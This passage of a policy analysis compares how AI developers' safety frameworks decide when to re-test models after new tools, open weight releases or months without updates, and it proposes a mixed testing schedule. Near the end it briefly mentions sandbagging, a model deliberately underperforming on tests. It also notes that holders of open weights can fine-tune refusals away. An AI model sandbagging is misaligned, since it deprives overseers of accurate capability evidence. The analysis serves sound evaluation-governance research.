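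The frameworks leave plenty of room for disagreement about whether new tools require a new evaluation. Meta and OpenAI both cover new tools or features, but only if the change is significant enough, and xAI makes any test optional. Microsoft would include the new tools in its next six-monthly screening. It would do an earlier, deeper assessment only if they materially changed the model's risk profile, and both of its examples of such a change involve fine-tuning.

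Whether Amazon would require a new evaluation depends partly on which of its documents one reads. Amazon refers to "model capabilities" in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and to "underlying capabilities" in its own framework. The first phrase fits this change better, because a model that can run code can do more even if its weights are the same. The change would still have to count as a major update.

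Anthropic and Google have no clear rule for an old model that gets new tools. Anthropic compares models with one another and doesn't say whether new tools can make an old model count as a more capable one. Google's procedure for updates starts when a round of post-training ends, and this change involved no post-training.

### Publishing the weights

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so the original assessment may no longer describe what an attacker could do with it.

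Microsoft's rule on repeating the deeper assessment fits this case well, because its first example of a material change is "the ability to fine-tune the model", which nobody outside the company had before publication. But the rule applies only after a first deeper assessment. If the model had never gone beyond the initial screening, publishing its weights wouldn't clearly trigger any test before the next six-monthly one.

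Meta is even more specific, promising to update a preparedness report when it moves a model from a closed deployment to an open release. It also rates cyber risk separately for each way of deploying a model, and tests models with additional fine-tuning before an open release. Suppose that when the model was available only through the API, it scored at most 70 percent on any category of simple hacking challenges. That is below the 75 percent trigger, so Meta could rate the model "moderate or lower". If fine-tuning raised the score to 78 percent, Meta would provisionally rate the model "high" for an open release and couldn't publish the weights until it had completed the harder tests.

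A new evaluation could also show that the old safeguards wouldn't work. For models with dangerous biological abilities, Meta gives an example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses harmful biology requests. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent under typical attacks. Someone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing, so a good score for the API version would offer little reassurance. Meta says it considers attackers who can do this when it evaluates open releases.

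OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can make an existing report inapplicable. It also says its tests should reflect the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. Here the company assessed the model for release through an API without fine-tuning, so it couldn't argue that the old report already covers releasing the weights.

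Whether xAI must re-evaluate a model before publishing its weights depends on what "wider deployment" means. xAI evaluates its models before their wider deployment, and publishing weights makes a model more widely available. But xAI doesn't say that a model it has already evaluated and released needs another evaluation at that point. If xAI considered the original evaluation sufficient, any further test would be optional.

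Amazon requires evaluations before new frontier models and major updates, and publishing the weights of an existing model is neither. Its security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights serve no purpose once anyone can download them. Amazon also says it trains models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but it doesn't promise to test that resistance again before publishing the weights.

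Anthropic's policy has no trigger for publishing weights either. The company would still have to discuss the decision later, because each Risk Report reviews noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in the previous report. That discussion could come months after the weights were published, when Anthropic could no longer recall the model. Google requires a full assessment before a model's first external release, but this model has already had one.

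### Nine months without an update

More testing can change a model's risk rating within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that the model met the critical threshold. Astra was still unreleased and may also have improved in those 25 days, but OpenAI attributed its conclusion to the additional evidence.

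In the nine-month example, Microsoft has to screen the model at least once, by the end of the sixth month. But the screening could miss the improvement, because Microsoft promises a serious effort to draw out a model's full abilities only in the deeper assessment. If it ran the same general benchmarks with its old prompts, the unchanged model would get about the same score. And if outsiders published a better method in the seventh month, the next screening might not happen until the twelfth.

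Anthropic would have to publish at least one Risk Report covering the model during this period. The report must include evaluation results, but they could be the original ones. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, which gives its staff a good reason to try the new methods but doesn't specifically require them to.

OpenAI recognises the problem most clearly. It treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolding and other techniques keep improving. It accounts for this uncertainty in its original assessment, monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". Google similarly sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels, and says it may test more often if progress makes the margin too small.

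A safety margin can replace some repeat tests, but only if it is larger than the gains that outsiders later achieve. Giving Muse Spark ten attempts at each hacking challenge instead of one raised its score by 13.6 percentage points. A developer that tested the model with one attempt and left a margin of ten points would have underestimated its ability.

The six-monthly decision in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* might not help, because OpenAI sees no need to update its report if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". In this example, the weights are the same but people can get more out of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether that counts as a change in capabilities, although it repeats in the same document that earlier results are only a lower bound.

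Meta would have to update its preparedness report if the new methods materially altered its earlier risk assessment. It gives two examples of changes that would do so, a major incident and a wider form of release, so a published prompting technique might not qualify. xAI would have three months left before its yearly assessment was due, and could choose to run a smaller evaluation in the meantime. Amazon evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", but doesn't specify any circumstances in which it would retest a model it hadn't updated, even if outsiders had found a way to make that model much better at hacking.

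## Should the trigger be fixed in advance or left to the company's judgement?

Most of the "depends" answers in the comparison of the five changes arise because the company decides at the time whether a change is big enough to require testing. It could instead commit in advance to a number or a date that triggers testing, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in their first frameworks. Evidence from 2026 supports some of the reasons for giving up fixed multiples of compute, but it also suggests that long gaps between tests are riskier.

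### The case for judgement

The industry makes its case most fully in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its report describes three kinds of assessment, which demand increasing amounts of work:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already tested, usually on benchmarks.
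- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of an attack scenario, with and without the model, and measures how much the model helps.

The Forum argues that comparing a model behind the frontier with an earlier model is usually enough. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one the company has safely released, a trial with hundreds of novices would add little. A fixed rule can require that trial anyway. If a company increased the effective compute of its small models from 10^23 to 10^25 operations, a rule that demanded a full assessment at every doubling would apply six times, although none of the models would exceed the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The biologists and hackers running those assessments would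 have less time to test the models that need it.

Compute is also a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, with reasoning training as the main example. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that lawmakers were relying on the size of the pre-training run just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 did about equally well at predicting text, the task of pre-training, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A trigger based only on pre-training would have treated the two models as nearly the same.

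Testing methods change quickly too. The Frontier Model Forum calls its account a snapshot and expects developers to replace benchmarks once strong models all score near the top. It also notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned. A company that wrote a particular benchmark or training stage into its framework could end up running a test its own experts considered useless.

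The developers' stated reasons for loosening their rules have more to do with workload. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests, and OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases. Microsoft's appeal to "emerging industry standards" is the weakest reason, because if every company follows the industry standard, one company's looser rule can justify another's.

### The case for a fixed rule

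Without a fixed rule, a company decides whether an update is "major" just when it wants to release it. Most updates are harmless, so an employee who decides against a test is usually right, while one who asks for a test delays the launch and usually finds no problem. Over time, those incentives push even conscientious people towards skipping tests. With a fixed rule, the company decides earlier, before anyone knows which product the rule will delay.

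Testing at fixed intervals also catches changes that nobody thought of as an update. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. The tests use 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to ones SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Most models' scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent in early November. That change is probably an improvement, but it shows that a model's behaviour can shift noticeably within a month of ordinary use. A shift in its answers to dangerous questions would be just as hard to notice without repeated tests. However, BioTIER measures refusals, so it can't show whether a model has become more capable.

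The third advantage of a fixed rule is that outsiders can check it, but this depends on what the rule measures. Anyone can count the days since the last published assessment. The old multiples, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, were precise, but outsiders could hardly check them because they depended on the company's private figures on training compute and on how much its methods had improved. A date or a score on a public benchmark is much easier to enforce. This matters under California's SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

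### Faster progress and the gap between tests

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI used a fixed sample from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards:

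0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

An improvement that used to take a year therefore takes about seven weeks at the new rate. METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sharp bend may be a measurement artefact. It adds that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small, but doubts that this explains the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and the sudden improvement may come from applying the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, the pace could slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

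Loss also captures only part of what makes a model capable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a follow-up note by METR researchers in which two indices that combine many capability tests show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, which could raise test scores without changing loss much. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

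A direct measure of capability is a better guide to testing intervals. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. That estimate covers one company and relies on an internal index, but other research also points to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

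The table shows how much progress at the old pace now fits between two tests, using both estimates:

| Interval between tests | If progress is twice as fast | If it is 7.1 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Six months | 1.8 years |
| Six months | One year | 3.5 years |
| One year | Two years | 7.1 years |

Even on the lower estimate, as much progress now happens between Microsoft's six-monthly screenings as used to happen in a year, and as much happens between xAI's yearly assessments as used to happen in two. Each company would have to halve its interval to keep the amount of progress between tests constant.

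These figures apply most directly to a company's newest models and to products it keeps updating. An unchanged model doesn't improve when its developer trains a better one. It may still become more dangerous if outsiders use newer AI systems to build better scaffolding for it, but the loss data doesn't show how quickly that happens.

### What happens to compute triggers

When a company makes faster progress by using more compute, it reaches a trigger based on raw compute sooner, as intended. But the model can also improve through better methods, with little change in the raw compute figure.

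Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, with a threefold increase from more compute and another threefold increase from better methods. Then better methods alone double the pace of progress. Because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, twice the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor:

9^2 = 81 = 3 × 27

Raw compute still grows only threefold in the year, so a company that tests after every fourfold rise in raw compute would run no tests. A company that tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute would run three, because effective compute would grow at least 64-fold (4^3) but less than 256-fold (4^4). At the earlier pace, it would have run one.

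The example is close to Cotra's reading of events at Anthropic. She estimates that doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. METR's report attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI systems that automate research. If that is right, rules based on raw compute, such as Meta's threshold of 10^26 operations and Microsoft's one-third rule for fine-tuning, will miss a growing share of the improvement. Effective compute is the better measure, but outsiders can't verify it.

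Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies instead use loss as a shared measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. He suggests that they agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would work more like a capability threshold than an evaluation trigger, because it would pause development until safeguards had improved. But the proposal revives the idea of a number set in advance, a year and a half after OpenAI abandoned its twofold rule.

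A trigger based on loss reflects better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of a raw compute trigger. But it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all of that progress came from post-training and reasoning. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between the two models. A six-month calendar trigger would have required at least five tests in that period.

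Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A trigger based on loss could create a similar incentive, since a company could avoid tests by improving its models through reinforcement learning instead.

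Different companies' loss figures aren't directly comparable either, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. A company could still use its own figures as an early warning. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. An unexpectedly large fall in loss would be a good reason to schedule dangerous-capability tests early, but a company should never skip those tests because the fall was small.

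### What the comparative studies measured

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, provide the most detailed scoring of the twelve frameworks then in existence. They applied 65 weighted criteria to each, which produced 780 separate scores with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

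| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Risk analysis and evaluation has by far the lowest ceiling. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its peers, but it would find much less to copy in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because other industries already have good models for governance, while developers are still working out how to analyse the risks of frontier AI. This explanation gives some support to companies that want room to change their methods.

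The 17 percent score concerns how much risk a company will accept and whether it has turned that limit into measurable thresholds, not how often it tests. The study covers continuous monitoring separately, under risk treatment. But a company that retests a model every month still needs a clear standard for judging the results.

Most companies qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Judgement is easier to defend when the person making it isn't responsible for the launch, but few of these companies had documented such an arrangement.

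Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a change log that gives reasons, they write, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Even a log may not help if the reasons are vague. Microsoft, for example, appeals to standards it doesn't name, so readers can't check its reasoning.

The study scores companies on their documented commitments, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures does badly. Applying the criteria also takes subjective judgement, and they come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is a coauthor of the study. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would choose different criteria. The study also predates the latest frameworks from Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

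METR's comparison is simpler, recording only whether each framework contains a given element. All twelve explain how the company will update the document, and nine have a rule on when to evaluate. METR counts a six-month interval the same as a vague promise to test before "major updates". The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found gaps in newer texts, in numerical thresholds and decision authority. These gaps would make a timing rule hard to apply even where a company has one.

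### Clear rules, compliance and results

These studies provide fairly good evidence that most companies' rules are unclear. They can't show whether companies followed their rules, or whether following them would have caught a dangerous change.

There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it comes from the companies. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Amazon and Meta have published evaluations that show they tested particular models, but outsiders can't count the updates they decided not to test. Compliance also means almost nothing as a measure when the rule is vague, because nobody can show that the company broke it. But companies may do more than they have to. The Frontier Model Forum says developers sometimes run evaluations outside the schedule in their frameworks.

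There is even less evidence on whether the rules work. Retesting Muse Spark 1.1 led Meta to add safeguards for outside developers' access, and Amazon strengthened its filters after a more thorough study of Nova 2.0 Lite. These cases show that new tests can reveal something important, but companies publish results only for the tests they ran, so it is unknown how often a skipped test would have done the same.

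Historical data can show which triggers would have been met. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is evidence against triggers based only on pre-training, and the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss is evidence for testing at fixed intervals. But a test done on time can still miss the danger if it uses weak prompts, and five tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might not have found anything that OpenAI's release tests missed.

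### A fixed minimum with judgement on top

The argument for leaving the trigger to a company's judgement is strongest for expensive assessments, because there is no good reason to run a study with hundreds of participants after every small update. Skipping an automated test that a company can finish in a day is much harder to justify, so the argument for fixed rules is strongest for tests of that kind.

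Under a reasonable mixed design, a company would run automated tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and before it releases an updated model, adds powerful tools or widens access. It would run a full assessment at least once a year, and whenever the test scores rose by a set margin above those of the last fully assessed version. Staff could order a test earlier, but could skip a required one only with a written exception from someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

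Suppose a company ships an update every month, an automated test takes one working day and a full assessment takes 20, the minimum that the European Code of Practice suggests for most risks. Full assessments of every update would take 240 working days a year. Twelve automated tests and two full assessments would take 52:

12 × 1 + 2 × 20 = 52

The saving answers much of the complaint about needless work, and the company would still test every update.

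Most parts of this design already exist. Microsoft has a fixed interval, Meta uses a numerical score to trigger harder tests, and Google compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed. But Microsoft's screening uses general benchmarks, Meta doesn't say when it will repeat its simple hacking challenges on a released model, and Google makes its short danger tests optional. A company that combined the stronger part of each rule would have a better trigger than any of the three now.

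The light tests are the weak point because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, two models can perform similarly on general assessments while one is better in a narrow area that matters for risk. A minimum test therefore has to cover the dangerous areas directly, with the best current prompts and tools. Repeating last year's test in last year's set-up would meet the schedule but reveal little. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. More frequent automated tests would not solve this, so the company would still need occasional full assessments even when the light scores stayed flat.

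A company should use its judgement to decide how far to go beyond the minimum. The Forum suggests considering, for example, how reversible a deployment is. Publishing weights is irreversible, so a company has good reason to run a full assessment first, whatever the light tests show.

A rule applied to each model may still miss a company's most advanced systems if the company keeps them for internal use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan for periodic assessments of a whole company's risk of losing control of its AI systems. These assessments don't depend on a launch or on the company deciding that a model is "significantly more capable". They would complement tests of individual models, because reviewers assessing an entire company have less time for each model.

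### Records of a decision not to test

A skipped test normally leaves nothing for an outsider to examine. A company could fix that with a short record, written before the release, that contained:

- the date and nature of the change, including any new tools, new users or new form of access
- the last fully assessed version, the date of that assessment and the compute added since
- the light test scores of both versions in the same set-up, with margins of error
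- the reason for not going further, and the evidence that would have led to a different decision
- the name or role of the person who decided, and whether that person was also responsible for the launch
- the date on which the decision expires

A reader who had the compute and scores since the last full assessment could spot a series of small updates that added up to a large one. The expiry date would prevent a company from relying indefinitely on a judgement that was sound when made.

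The company would need a similar log for the rule itself, with the old wording, the new wording and a specific reason for each change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an example of such a log for a different kind of commitment. It keeps the original text of former safety goals, with their target dates and outcomes. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, was to build a better internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic recorded that it completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list 13 days later. Readers can compare the goal with the outcome, which is hard to do when a company replaces one framework with another without keeping such a record.

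Companies will want to keep some of this confidential, since detailed results could help attackers or competitors. Cotra recounts that the public version of METR's investigation of Anthropic left out most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. A company could publish the date, the type of change, the decision and the expiry date, and give the scores and reasoning to a regulator or an independent reviewer. The reviewer would also need to see the full list of updates, because a company could otherwise leave out the decisions hardest to defend.
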